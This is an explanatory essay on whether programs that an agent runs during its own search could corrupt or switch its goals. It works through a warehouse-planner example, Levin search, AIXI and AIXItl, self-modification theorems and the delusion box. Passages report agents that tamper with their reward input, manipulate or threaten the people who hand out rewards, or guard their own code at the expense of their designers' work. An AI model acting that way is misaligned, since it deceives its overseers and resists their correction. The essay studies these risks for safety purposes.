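# Whether an agent's internal search subprocesses could hack its own goal system

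## The question, its origins and the concepts it needs

Many artificial agents decide what to do by searching. They generate possible plans, rate each against an objective and carry out one that rates well. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a paper on optimisers that arise inside machine-learning systems, counts planning algorithms as optimisers for this reason. When the plans are lists of moves, as in a chess program, rating them is safe because a list of moves does nothing while the agent examines it. Other agents search through programs and often have to run an unfamiliar program to learn what it does, so they execute a great deal of code that nobody has inspected.

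The question is whether a program that an agent runs during a search could leave the agent pursuing a different goal when the search ends. Breaking an agent seems easier than redirecting it, and a search usually runs its simplest programs first, so some program might stop the machine long before any program changed its goal.

Agents that somebody builds have machinery inside the world that a program could reach, unlike idealised agents such as AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined and which no computer could run. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of its own environment, treats the agent as a physical system whose parts can be modified and can work at cross purposes. In the web version, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives three reasons why an agent might end up with conflicting parts: subgoals, pointers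 and search. For instance, an agent that builds houses may need a subsystem for stairs, but it should not start one whose only goal is stairs.

### A planner that runs programs

Suppose a warehouse uses a planning agent to direct its carts. Every minute the planner faces a small problem, such as which cart should fetch which parcel, when to charge a battery, or how much packing tape to order. For each problem it writes many short programs and runs them one after another. Each program prints a plan. The planner's scoring code simulates the plan, adds 10 points for every parcel that leaves on time, and subtracts 1 point for every hundred metres driven and 100 for every collision. The planner acts on the plan with the highest total and saves the program that produced it in a library, from which later searches reuse pieces.

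All of this sits in one memory of 10,000 numbered cells, each holding eight bits.

| Cells | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–99 | Goal record: the weights 10, −1 and −100 in cells 0, 1 and 2, the rest spare |
| 100–1,999 | Scoring code |
| 2,000–3,999 | Search loop: writes, starts and stops the programs, then picks the best |
| 4,000–5,999 | Library of past winners |
| 6,000–9,999 | Workspace: the program now running, and its output |

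The planner as a whole is the parent agent. The computation it starts to solve one problem is a search subprocess, and each program the subprocess tries is a candidate program. Cells 0 to 1,999 make up the goal system, which stores the agent's goals and ranks outcomes by them.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design study from the institute that later became MIRI, distinguishes the content of a goal from its representation in the computer's memory. Here the content is that parcels should leave on time, and the representation is the number 10 in cell 0, which a stray instruction can overwrite.

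On a machine with no protection, an instruction that writes to memory cell 0 is as valid as one that writes to cell 6,000. Isolation limits what a candidate program can read and write, and working program searches have long used it. Schmidhuber's *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* describes a system that stores successful code from earlier tasks in memory that later programs cannot modify, and that gives no program more running time than its probability multiplied by the total search time. The system learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks. The time limit matters as much as the protected memory, because without it a candidate program that loops forever would never return control.

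A crash is a failure after which the agent stops working. A candidate program that divides by zero and halts in its workspace does not cause a crash, as long as the planner's search loop moves on to the next candidate. Overwriting the search loop, however, would probably cause one.

### Program length, and why short programs come first

A computer stores a program as a string of binary digits, or bits, and the program's length is the number of bits. There are 2 strings of one bit, 4 of two bits and 2ⁿ of n bits, so there are about a thousand of ten bits, a million of twenty and a billion of thirty. Because there are infinitely many long programs, a search that began with them would never reach the short ones.

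Levin search, devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, turns this into a schedule. It runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of length *l* a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time, so each extra bit halves the share. (The Solomonoff prior weights hypotheses by the same halving.) A real computer cannot run infinitely many programs at once, so the search works in phases. With a budget of 1,024 steps, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps, a 10-bit program gets one, and an 11-bit program gets none until the budget doubles.

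*Universal Search* (2003), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a simplified form in which the programs are listed in order and the first gets half the time, the second a quarter, and the third an eighth. If the fastest program for a problem is number *i* on the list, the whole search takes at most 2ⁱ times as long as that program alone. In the version that allocates time by program length, the bound is 2ˡ times the successful program's running time, including the time needed to check its answer, where *l* is the program's length in bits. The search therefore finds a 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps within about a million steps, but may take a trillion to find a 30-bit program that runs equally fast.

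In the warehouse planner, picking out one of 10,000 cells takes 14 bits. With 4 more bits for the kind of instruction and 8 for the value, a complete instruction to write a number to a cell takes 26 bits. If the planner uses Levin search without isolation and is still running when its budget reaches 2²⁶ steps (about 67 million), it will have tried every possible single write to its own goal record and to its search loop. A harmful program therefore almost certainly exists for an unprotected machine. The open questions are which kind of harm happens first and what state it leaves the agent in.

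### Through memory, through the score, through the answer

A candidate program can corrupt the planner in three ways.

Corruption through memory happens when a candidate program writes to parts of the machine it was not meant to reach. In the warehouse, a program with a faulty loop counts past cell 9,999, wraps round to cell 0 and writes −10 there. Its own plan is worthless and loses, but from then on every parcel that leaves on time subtracts 10 points from a plan's score instead of adding 10.

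Suppose instead that isolation holds and the fault lies in the scoring code. In corruption through the score, a candidate program gains influence by getting a rating it has not earned. For example, if the warehouse simulator counts a parcel twice when a plan lists it twice, a program that prints one parcel number four hundred times gets the highest score. The planner then acts on that plan and adds the program to its library, where later searches will find it.

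In corruption through the answer, the subprocess stays within its limits but returns a result that steers the parent agent towards other ends. This requires neither a stray write nor a scoring error. For example, the planner might ask for a better program to forecast orders and get one that is right about every past week the planner can test. Once installed, the program overstates demand for one supplier's goods, and the planner orders too many of them even though its goal record is intact.

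A remedy for one of these problems can be useless against another. Perfect isolation prevents corruption through memory but doesn't stop the simulator's double counting. In a system with a locked library, like Schmidhuber's, a program that had won through a scoring error would be protected along with the sound ones. Correct scoring code would still pass the forecasting program, because every forecast the planner could check was right.

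### What counts as a goal switch

A goal switch is a change after which the agent competently pursues a different goal. Unlike a wrong answer, it must outlast the subprocess that caused it and affect later choices unrelated to the problem that subprocess was solving.

If a candidate program proposes a route on which two carts collide, and the scoring code misses the collision, the harm is limited to that minute, because the planner ranks the next minute's plans as it did before. A −10 in cell 0 affects all of the planner's decisions, even though the damage began in a routing problem. The planner now sends carts by the shortest route to take back parcels already waiting at the loading door, since it loses 1 point for every hundred metres of driving and 10 for every parcel that leaves on time. It also orders no packing tape, because a parcel that nobody can seal will not leave on time. It can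 still plan both effectively because the search and the simulator still work.

The definition requires competence so that it excludes simple breakdowns. A crashed planner also makes parcels late, since no cart fetches them, but it is not searching for ways to hold them back and would not counter a worker who carried one out by hand. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the similar example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm inside it and not on the result it brings about.

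In a case between the crash and the goal switch, a candidate program scrambles part of the scoring code, and the planner keeps running but ranks plans by meaningless scores. It has lost its goal without gaining another. Yudkowsky considered a similar case, a mind that always picks the first option in alphabetical order. He wrote that its actions would cancel each other out, and that if it could modify itself, it would soon tear itself apart or end in a string of error messages.

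Corruption through the answer fits the definition least neatly. The forecasting program outlasts the search that found it, and its forecast of orders affects purchasing, staffing and battery charging, so both conditions may hold even if every cell of the goal system is unchanged. Inspecting only the goal record would miss such a switch, so the test has to be what the agent goes on to pursue across many choices. Changed cells are evidence of a goal switch, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

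### Origins

The early phrase that sounds most like this problem is "subgoal stomp", but it meant something else. In his message *Re: Singurapture* of 30 April 2001, Yudkowsky replied to a mailing-list joke about a computer called HAL that sets out to end an epidemic and bring peace, and concludes that it should eliminate "carbon-based bipeds". He described this as a subgoal stomping on a supergoal. In his vocabulary, a supergoal is something the agent values for itself, while a subgoal is a step towards a supergoal and has value only because it leads there. For example, if an event has an 83 per cent chance of leading to an outcome worth 14.81, the event is worth 12.29, and if the outcome loses value, the event loses value in proportion.

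*Creating Friendly AI*, which appeared that June, has a section on the subject, with the example of an AI that is asked to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. Yudkowsky thought this could happen if the AI didn't look far enough ahead to notice the harm, or if its programmers were reckless enough to make the proof a supergoal. Neither case involves a subprocess that rewrites anything. The Alignment Forum's later wiki entry on *subgoal stomp* is closer to the present question because it includes the case in which a bug lets a subgoal replace the supergoal.

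Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky rejected the idea of a rogue subgoal outright. He wrote that subgoals "do not have independent decisive power", because a higher-level process takes every action, including every change the agent makes to itself, and evaluates actions only by how well they serve the supergoals. This argument is convincing for entries in a list of goals, but a candidate program is different because it executes. The planner decides whether to start the program. Once the program is running, its instructions take effect one by one without any ranking of their consequences, so it can write to cell 0 without approval.

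Yudkowsky was aware of danger from code that an agent runs inside itself. He proposed that a mature AI test its own character by simulating altered and possibly hostile versions of itself, but warned that a software sandbox would put only "one small barrier" in such a version's way. He suggested that the AI should be able to see every thought of this "shadowself", which should not be able to see the AI's thoughts. Two layers of safeguards would surround the shadowself, and if the inner layer failed even once, the practice should end, perhaps permanently. He expected that sealing off the goal system, as Douglas Lenat had done in his program EURISKO, would work for early AIs but not in the long term.

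The discussion continued on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Bill Hibbard had proposed machines that learn by reinforcement, with human happiness as the reward. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: FAI and SSSM*, a message of 12 December, objected that a simple system of this kind would freeze its own goals as soon as it could modify itself. Such a system judges every action by its present goals, and a module that changes those goals makes them less likely to be achieved, so the system would remove every part of itself that rewrites its highest goals. Hibbard (2002), a reply under the same title, quotes Yudkowsky's sentence making this point in order to dispute it, and the sentence can be mistaken for Hibbard's own. Hibbard argued that reinforcement learning is not an optional module, because a mind that cannot predict the universe perfectly will always need it. He agreed that the system would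 avoid changes that conflicted with its values, and he welcomed this because it would lock the machine into serving human happiness. He also conceded that nobody could prove that the values would never drift.

Yudkowsky argues that an agent that understands what one of its parts will do to its goals has a reason to remove that part. By the same reasoning, it has a reason to build good isolation before it starts searching. But the argument assumes that the agent knows the effect beforehand. This holds for the reinforcement module, which has been there from the start and has a plain purpose, but not for a candidate program that the planner has never seen before and runs because it does not know what the program will do.

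On 31 December 2003 Wei Dai asked in a post to SL4 why human beings are not faithful servants of their genes. People evolved hardwired desires and a susceptibility to philosophies that favour having children. Birth control got round the desires, and ideas that spread faster than genes can adapt weakened the philosophies. Dai expected a superintelligence to get round its designers' constraints as easily. The LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* lists the post as a forerunner of the idea of daemons, which are optimisers with their own aims that arise inside another optimisation process. The post's last paragraph bears directly on the present question. Dai wrote there that if a superintelligence consists of several internal agents, its designers could try to make the channels between those agents unfit for passing on memes, ideas that spread from mind to mind. Dai later republished the text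 as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment* and judged that it had aged well except for that last paragraph, but did not say what was wrong with it. The warehouse example shows one difficulty, which is that the planner starts its subprocesses to get their output, and that output can be a whole program.

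## What formal models of ideal agents say, and what changes when one is built

The warehouse planner is vulnerable because its goal record, its search loop and its candidate programs share one memory. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, searches every possible program, but it is a formula and has no memory that a program could overwrite. Comparing AIXI with machines that approximate it helps separate the dangers of the search itself from the dangers of running the search on a real machine.

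### AIXI's rule for choosing an action

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes AIXI, an agent that interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can without knowing beforehand what kind of environment it is in. AIXI deals with this by considering every program that could be producing its observations.

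In cycle *k*, it gives each policy *p* the value

V(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ)

and takes the next action of the policy with the highest value. The symbols have these meanings:

- *k* is the current cycle, and *m* is the last cycle whose reward counts.
- *p* is a policy, a program that turns the history so far into the next action.
- *q* is a program that might be the environment. It takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. The sum (Σ) runs over every *q* that reproduces exactly what the agent has observed so far.
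- ℓ(*q*) is the length of *q* in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight that the Solomonoff prior gives it.
- rₖ to rₘ are the rewards that *q* outputs in cycles *k* to *m* when *p* supplies the actions.

Suppose only two environment programs still fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5, with weights 1/8 and 1/32. One policy would earn 4 points if the shorter program is the true environment and nothing if the longer one is, for a value of 0.5. A second policy would earn 1 point in the first case and 20 in the second, for a value of 0.125 + 0.625 = 0.75, so AIXI follows it. If the next observation contradicts the 5-bit program, that program drops out of the sum and the first policy may become better.

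Nobody can compute this rule exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and there is no general method for determining which programs will ever produce an output.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau write a more general form of the rule as a recursion. The value of an action is the average value of the situations that could follow it, taken over the possible observations. The value of a situation is its utility now plus the value of the best action available there. The rule therefore assumes that the agent will also pick the best action at every later step, and it doesn't cover cases where something else picks the action.

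Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Each machine reads the other's output, but they calculate on "mutually inaccessible work tapes". A program *q* is a mathematical function that takes actions and returns observations and rewards. In the warehouse, a stray instruction could write −10 to cell 0, but *q* has no such cell to write to. AIXI uses the output of *q* only to check it against the past and to add up future rewards. A program that loops forever does no harm either, because it fails to produce the required output. The formula therefore cannot express corruption through memory, so the omission is not evidence that such corruption is improbable.

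In an online argument about AIXI, one participant compared this kind of agent to a theorem prover, which searches through possible proofs of one theorem. Its search space doesn't include picking an easier theorem, or giving up on proofs and being happy. His opponent imagined a robot whose reward depends on seeing a happy puppy through its camera. Given a printer and tape, the robot would print a picture of a puppy and tape it in front of the lens. Both were right, because they were talking about different things. The robot cheats its designers by changing the input to its reward function, but it leaves the function alone, so its goal hasn't changed.

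A programming error can add what the theorem prover's search space lacks, an entry that changes the system's goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that sets the agent's utility function, which ranks outcomes, to a constant 1. The strings that the agent searches therefore include one that replaces its goal. The comparison with the theorem prover holds only as long as the system treats every candidate as a proof, a move or a plan and never as an instruction to itself.

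AIXI can at least represent corruption through the answers a program returns, and some theorists argue that such a program, *q*, could shape its predictions to influence whoever uses them.

### AIXItl and its proof condition

Hutter defined AIXItl, an agent that a computer could run in principle. It searches through programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate, *w*, of the reward it would collect from that point on. A program can output any number as its estimate, so picking the highest estimate would be useless without a check.

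Hutter's check is a condition called valid approximation. A candidate program satisfies it if, in every cycle and after every possible history, its estimate is no higher than the value that AIXI's formula assigns to following that program. AIXItl admits a candidate only if a formal proof of this exists, and it considers only proofs up to a fixed length. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Write out every string of the permitted proof length, and keep the programs for which one of these strings is a valid proof of the condition.
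2. Discard any program longer than *l* bits.
3. Put a timer on each of the rest. If a program has not answered within *t* steps, stop it and record an estimate of 0 with an arbitrary action.
4. Run all the remaining programs on the history so far, and send their outputs to a separate tape.
5. Choose the program with the highest estimate.
6. Carry out its action, read the new observation and reward, and go back to step 4.

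Each cycle takes on the order of *t* × 2ˡ steps. Suppose programs can be up to 100 bits long, which is about as much information as twelve letters of ordinary text, and each runs for 1,000 steps. A cycle then takes roughly 10³³ steps, and a computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40 million years to choose one action. The search for proofs happens only once, but it normally takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

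The proof condition blocks one form of corruption through the score. A candidate whose estimate exceeds its expected reward cannot pass step 1, whatever trick produces the estimate, so it cannot win as the warehouse program did by listing one parcel four hundred times.

However, the condition ties the estimate to the reward, and the reward may itself be wrong. If the sensor that determines rewards counts parcels twice, a candidate that exploits this error will collect the extra reward, so its high estimate is correct. Hutter recognised a problem of this kind when he wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might raise their rewards by manipulating or threatening the people who hand them out.

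A candidate can also steer AIXItl badly without overstating its value. Suppose program A sends every cart to the far end of the warehouse and correctly estimates its value at 100 points, because it would complete a large collection there over the next ten minutes. One minute later, A outputs an estimate of 0, which the proof condition allows because it forbids only estimates that are too high. AIXItl then switches to program B, which estimates 20 points and can't finish the collection, so the trip is wasted even though every estimate was valid. Some other candidate might be able to finish the collection, but the proof condition doesn't guarantee it.

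Hutter lists a related weakness, which is that a program might steer the environment in a direction it is specialised for, making it hard for other programs to take over. He compares this to continuing someone else's game of chess, and expects less trouble when a task divides into separate episodes, as chess does into games. His optimality theorem does not remove the problem, because it ranks programs by their estimates, showing that AIXItl's is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof.

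AIXItl relies on the timer in step 3 and the separate tape in step 4 to prevent corruption through memory. Both are forms of isolation, and Hutter assumes that they work. A proof about a program's estimates doesn't cover what the program does to a faulty computer. A program whose estimates are all correct could still contain the 26-bit instruction that ruins the warehouse planner.

### Putting AIXItl inside the world

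Hutter noted that a body brings new difficulties. A robot earns less reward when its hardware fails, so it has a reason to maintain itself, but its battery may run out before it learns to recharge. He concluded that an autonomous robot needs some built-in ability to survive.

Critics of the model devised a game to show another problem with it. The game's simulated world has two cells, and each robot's program is stored in numbered memory slots, called registers, that other robots can inspect. A robot named Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1. Omega is in the right cell with cargo worth $100. After five steps, Rob's score is the value of the cargo held by robots in the left cell.

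Omega is willing to trade its cargo for Rob's, but only if it can be certain that Rob will keep the bargain. It doesn't have the computing power to simulate Rob, so it reads Rob's first eight registers. They must contain a simple, fixed program that will drop Rob's cargo on the next turn and then wait. To win, Rob has to do the following:

1. Move to the right cell.
2. Rewrite its registers so that they pass Omega's inspection.
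3. Drop the $1 cargo while Omega drops the $100 cargo.
4. Pick up the $100 cargo.
5. Return to the left cell.

A short program written for the purpose can do this, but AIXItl never can, no matter how often it plays or how high its limits are. Its actions reach only Rob's output register. The code that computes those actions is in other registers, which AIXItl cannot change.

The game requires a deliberate change to the agent's own code, while a stray write is an accident, but AIXItl can account for neither, because its model of the world leaves out the machine that runs it. One of the critics pointed out that AIXItl might notice that its memory chips hold the same values as its own calculations and still not pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from changing those values, because it assumes the calculations will continue regardless. AIXItl would therefore not see the reason for isolation that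 follows from Yudkowsky's argument, even if its builders had left its candidate programs unconfined.

Defenders of AIXItl proposed, among other replies, connecting its output to its own program registers so that it could rewrite itself. The critics answered that the result would stop being AIXItl after the first step, and that Hutter's theorems would no longer apply to it. Another commenter, who did not share the critics' conclusions, also expected this agent to do badly, because he thought it would start without a good model of its own code and the first replacement it installed would very probably do nothing useful. He had no experiment to support this prediction, but if he was right, an agent that experiments blindly on itself is more likely to break than to acquire a new goal.

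A more careful proposal was to keep a backup of AIXItl and run its output as a temporary program. The temporary program would be written in a language in which every program eventually halts, would have no direct access to the backup, and would always end by reloading it. Its proposer admitted that something else in the environment could still damage the backup. A third defender blamed the wiring between AIXItl and the robot. He argued that no program, however intelligent, can use a move that the robot cannot perform. This is a fair defence of AIXItl as mathematics, but anyone who builds it still has to choose how to connect it to the robot.

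Bensinger (2014) argued more broadly, in *The Problem with AIXI*, that all of AIXI's hypotheses concern its own inputs and their possible causes, so it cannot directly represent a world in which it does not exist. The standard example in this debate is that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. One reader replied that mistakes of exactly that kind would have maimed or killed his children if their parents had not watched them. Bensinger agreed that the right architecture would not be enough without suitable experience. He also said he would be proved wrong if AIXI could begin without a concept of death and eventually arrive at one.

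Another reader described a case in which it might. Suppose the agent runs on several machines that are in different places and share their data. Each time somebody destroys one, the agent can no longer observe or act in that place. It could learn from this to protect the machines it has left.

Bensinger also collected comments from three anonymous AIXI specialists, one of whom thought the objection failed even for an agent on a single chip. The specialist argued that AIXI can represent death as an endless blank observation with the lowest possible reward, which a program can easily produce. The specialist treated tampering the same way. If somebody alters the robot so that action 1 has the effect of action 2 after cycle 718, AIXI faces a slightly different environment, and some program in the sum already describes it as long as the alteration is computable.

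This answer partly covers a corrupted goal. Suppose a stray write reverses a weight in the goal system in cycle 718. From then on, the agent's actions differ from those its original rule would have chosen, and a program can describe the difference. An intact AIXI that had seen enough smaller accidents could foresee the loss and avoid it. But after the write, the original rule no longer chooses the actions, and the agent will use whatever it learns to pursue the corrupted goal.

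A supporter of AIXI later proposed a modified agent meant to make this kind of learning more dependable. The agent ignores the record of what it did and recalculates at every step what it would have chosen. Before giving it any powerful tools, engineers interfere with its hardware in harmless ways. When the agent sees its arm do something other than what it calculated, it learns that physical events can corrupt its actions, and it can then infer that an anvil would corrupt them permanently. The proposal includes a proof that, if the corruption is computable, the modified agent earns as much reward as AIXI would in an environment with the corruption built in.

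The proof assumes that the recalculation is always correct. That assumption is reasonable for a fault between the decision and the arm, but a candidate program that overwrites the goal record damages the calculation itself. The proposal therefore does not protect against the warehouse accident.

Two 2012 papers by Orseau and Ring put the agent's machinery inside the environment from the start. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* treats the agent's memory as part of the environment, which can modify it. In that setting, Orseau and Ring find that only truly random behaviour is optimal in some environments. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* defines a measure of intelligence for an agent whose environment computes it, can alter it, and limits it in time and space. Such models can represent corruption through memory, but estimating its probability would still require describing a particular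 machine and the programs that run on it.

### When an agent would choose to rewrite itself

Other results concern agents that know they can change themselves. Ring and Orseau begin with an agent that can change only what it perceives. They place a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. The box runs any program the agent sends it and can replace the agent's observations and rewards. An agent that learns from rewards between 0 and 1 can program the box to output a reward of 1 forever.

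They calculate when the agent would use the box. Let *P* be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and *r* the average reward it expects without using the box. If the agent uses the box, its expected reward is at least *P*. If it doesn't, its expected reward is less than *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*). The first figure is higher when *P* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will therefore use the box by the time it thinks the box is more than two-thirds likely to exist.

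Ring and Orseau argue that agents seeking a particular goal or trying to predict their observations would use the box too. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not use it constantly, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

They then let the environment read and write the agent's code. In the simplest case, the only alternative to the original code is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and receives no reward. The reward-seeking agent then has the same best strategy as an agent that aims only to keep its original code, since only that code keeps the delusion box set to a reward of 1. Such an agent would guard its code and neglect the work its designers wanted.

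The model leaves out the possibility that unknown programs damage the planner while it runs them. The agent's code lies inside the environment, but an infinitely fast device outside the environment executes it, so the search cannot damage anything while it runs. The code changes only when the environment alters it or when the agent outputs a new version as part of its action.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, much as Yudkowsky had earlier, that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. Everitt and colleagues formalise this argument and look for cases in which it fails. In their model, every action includes both something the agent does in the world and a choice of the utility function it will use in the next step. The agent can keep its current function or choose from many others.

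What the agent chooses depends on how it values the future. Suppose the warehouse planner can send a command that makes its scoring code give every plan full marks:

- A planner that judges each future by the scores it will give at that time sends the command, because everything will then look perfect.
- A planner that takes no account of the command's effect on its own later decisions has no reason either to send it or to avoid it, so it might send it for some trivial advantage.
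- A planner that foresees the effect and judges it by its present scores expects carts to stand idle and parcels to leave late, so it does not send the command.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the third kind of agent is safe in their model. Even if it can change itself in any way at any time, every optimal policy leaves its behaviour essentially unmodified. This strengthens an earlier result by Hibbard, which showed only that some optimal policy does so. The result holds without a penalty for self-modification, so the agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

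The theorem is about the action an agent selects after comparing the alternatives. In the warehouse, the stray write happens during the comparison. The planner runs a candidate program to evaluate that program's plan, and the program overwrites cell 0 before the planner has selected anything. The planner never evaluated or selected the new goal. An agent can satisfy every condition of the theorem when a search begins but not when it ends.

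Everitt and colleagues say that one of their assumptions is reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity, meaning that its observations do not depend on changes it makes to itself. They also count a Mars rover damaging its computer by driving into a rock as a change to its future policy. A good planner would avoid the rock if it foresaw the collision, but it may have no way to foresee damage from a candidate program that has never run before.

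The theory could include the accident by treating "start a search" as an action with a known risk. Suppose one search in a million corrupts the goal system, a loss of 10 million points by the planner's present scores. The expected loss is 10 points per search, so if an average search improves the plan by 50 points, the planner should go ahead. After a million searches, it will probably have suffered a goal switch that it was right to risk. A planner that cares about its goals therefore does not avoid every accident, and it can weigh the risk this way only if it knows the odds.

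### Two designs that limit what a program can change

Schmidhuber designed two program-searching systems that address these problems in different ways. One of them, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, learned the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. While a candidate program runs, it can write to its own working data and add instructions to its own code. It can copy pieces of the protected earlier solutions and edit the copies. It can also change the probabilities with which the search picks the next instruction, and so influence the search that is testing it.

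The system also saves each old value on a stack before a program overwrites it. When the program fails or runs out of time, the system restores the old values from the stack, so the next candidate starts from the same state. The backup proposal for AIXItl relied on the same idea.

If the warehouse planner worked like this, a program that wrote −10 to cell 0 would do little harm. The planner would have saved the 10 and would put it back when the program stopped. But this works only if every write passes through the part of the system that saves old values and no program can overwrite the code that restores them. A program that destroyed this code would crash the planner or permanently damage it. Restoring old values also doesn't protect against a program that passes a faulty test, because the system keeps successful programs.

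The Gödel machine permits much larger changes. As Everitt and colleagues describe it, the machine can rewrite any part of its own source code at any step, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. In Schmidhuber's design, one part of the machine interacts with the outside world while another searches for proofs by running candidate programs, which he calls proof techniques. These programs can read the whole machine, write to a temporary work area, extend a proof with valid steps, and propose a program that would carry out the rewrite. The machine clears the work area and the unfinished proof before it tests the next candidate.

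The Gödel machine makes a rewrite only if it has proved that doing so now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. This test is stricter than AIXItl's, which requires only a proof that a program does not overrate itself. The machine would not adopt the warehouse's forecasting program on its past record alone. Because the machine judges rewrites by its present utility function, it resembles the safe kind of agent in Everitt and colleagues' theorem.

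The Gödel machine's proofs depend on a formal description of its own hardware. If the real hardware lets a proof technique write outside its work area, contrary to that description, the proofs do not apply to the real machine. A Gödel machine also can't correct a badly chosen utility function. Ring and Orseau note that it would not prevent an agent from using the delusion box, because the box is an improvement by the agent's own measure.

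An agent that uses proofs to reason about itself also faces a problem in logic. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that approve a change to themselves only if they can prove it meets a set standard. Such an agent must reason about a successor that also relies on proofs. If its logic allows too little of this reasoning, the agent cannot approve even obviously good changes, but a logic that allows too much becomes inconsistent. An inconsistent logic can prove any statement, so the agent could find a valid proof in favour of an obviously bad change, including one that replaces its goal.

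## The argument that a crash comes before a goal switch

Isolation, backups and proofs all take effort to build. There is an argument that an agent without any of them is safer than it looks, because a search through programs would break the agent long before it changed the agent's goal:

1. A search that favours short programs runs them before long ones.
2. A program needs only a few bits to break the machine that runs it.
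3. A program needs many more bits to change the agent's goal, because it has to find the goal record, write a usable new goal there and leave everything else working.
4. When the agent breaks, the search stops.
5. The agent therefore crashes before it reaches any program that would change its goal.

If this is right, the builders of an unprotected agent would easily notice their mistake because the agent would crash. The argument covers only corruption through memory. Even a well-isolated planner can find a program that wins through a scoring error or returns a misleading forecast, and neither would cause a crash because neither corrupts memory.

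Altair's *Computation Hazards* (2012), a summary of discussions on the forum LessWrong, contains several parts of the argument but not all of it. Altair defines a computation hazard as a large harm that may come merely from running a vast amount of computation. For example, a program might predict people by simulating them in such detail that the simulated people suffer. He reasons that a large computation runs many different algorithms, many of which are hazardous, so a larger computation is more likely to run a hazardous one. But he adds that an algorithm has to be fairly complex to do harm, and he finds it intuitively clear that no eight-bit program could be a hazard on a normal computer.

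In the comments, one reader says that a complex universe that starts a search through all programs "still runs the simple ones first". Another suggests that an agent running simulations "could stumble upon a highly optimized program which takes it over". No commenter combines the two points to ask whether the search would break the agent before such a program could take it over.

Some readers doubted the claim about eight-bit programs. Altair was thinking of harms like suffering, and a crash requires much less. The processors in ordinary PCs have a one-byte instruction that halts the processor until it receives an outside signal. Operating systems block ordinary programs from using it, but on a machine with no protection, eight bits could be enough to stop the whole machine.

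### The arithmetic

Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program that crashes an agent is 40 bits long and the shortest that gives it a working new goal is 140. The 140 bits might consist of 30 to locate the goal record, 80 to spell out the new goal and 30 to write it in the right format.

Under the Solomonoff prior, the two weights differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. An agent that chose each bit of its candidate programs by flipping a coin would run the crashing program about 10³⁰ times for every time it ran the other one.

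Levin search also counts running time, since a program of *l* bits costs the search 2ˡ times the steps that the program needs. Suppose the crash takes 10 steps and the goal switch 1,000, on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second:

| | Crash | Goal switch |
|---|---|---|
| Length (invented) | 40 bits | 140 bits |
| Steps needed (invented) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Cost to the search | 10¹³ steps | 10⁴⁵ steps |
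| Time on this computer | 11 microseconds | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |

The agent has two separate protections. The crash comes first because of the 100-bit gap. Even if nothing crashed, the search would never reach the goal switch in practice, because the switch is 140 bits long. An objection can defeat one protection without defeating the other.

A critic in the comments on *Computation Hazards* relied on the second, doubting that brute force could get anywhere near 10¹⁰⁰⁰ even if the whole galaxy were turned into computing hardware. That limit is very generous, since there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of about 3,300 bits, or 415 bytes. A 140-bit program is far below it, but is still ruled out because a real computer can perform far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

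The critic also thought that a search would manage Turing machines with five or six states, where a state is roughly a line in the machine's table of rules, but would never get to those with seven. The critic's reason was that running every machine to the end means waiting for the slowest, and that wait grows faster than any function a computer can calculate as states are added. But Levin search starts each program without waiting for the previous one to finish. There are 2⁷⁰ seven-state machines that use two symbols, so a search that gave each of them the weight of a 70-bit program would have started every one within 2⁷⁰ steps, or about 20 minutes on the computer in the table, though most would have run for only a single step by then.

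The critic acknowledged that practical searches limit running time. In the critic's view, if such a search selects its programs, the danger comes from the selection; otherwise, the search is no more dangerous than brute force. Altair agreed that a computation that runs most algorithms is unrealistic and said he had included it mostly for philosophical interest and completeness.

### Programs that run for a long time

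Another reason the critic thought practical searches are safe is that dangerous programs probably run for a long time relative to their length, and a search designed to finish in reasonable time avoids such programs. The critic's example was a small program that runs Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by fixed rules, until the grid is empty. Nobody can easily tell when, or whether, such a program will stop.

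Levin search penalises slow programs. Doubling a program's running time adds the same penalty as lengthening it by one bit, so a 50-bit program that needs 2⁹⁰ steps gets the same total penalty as a 140-bit program that needs one step.

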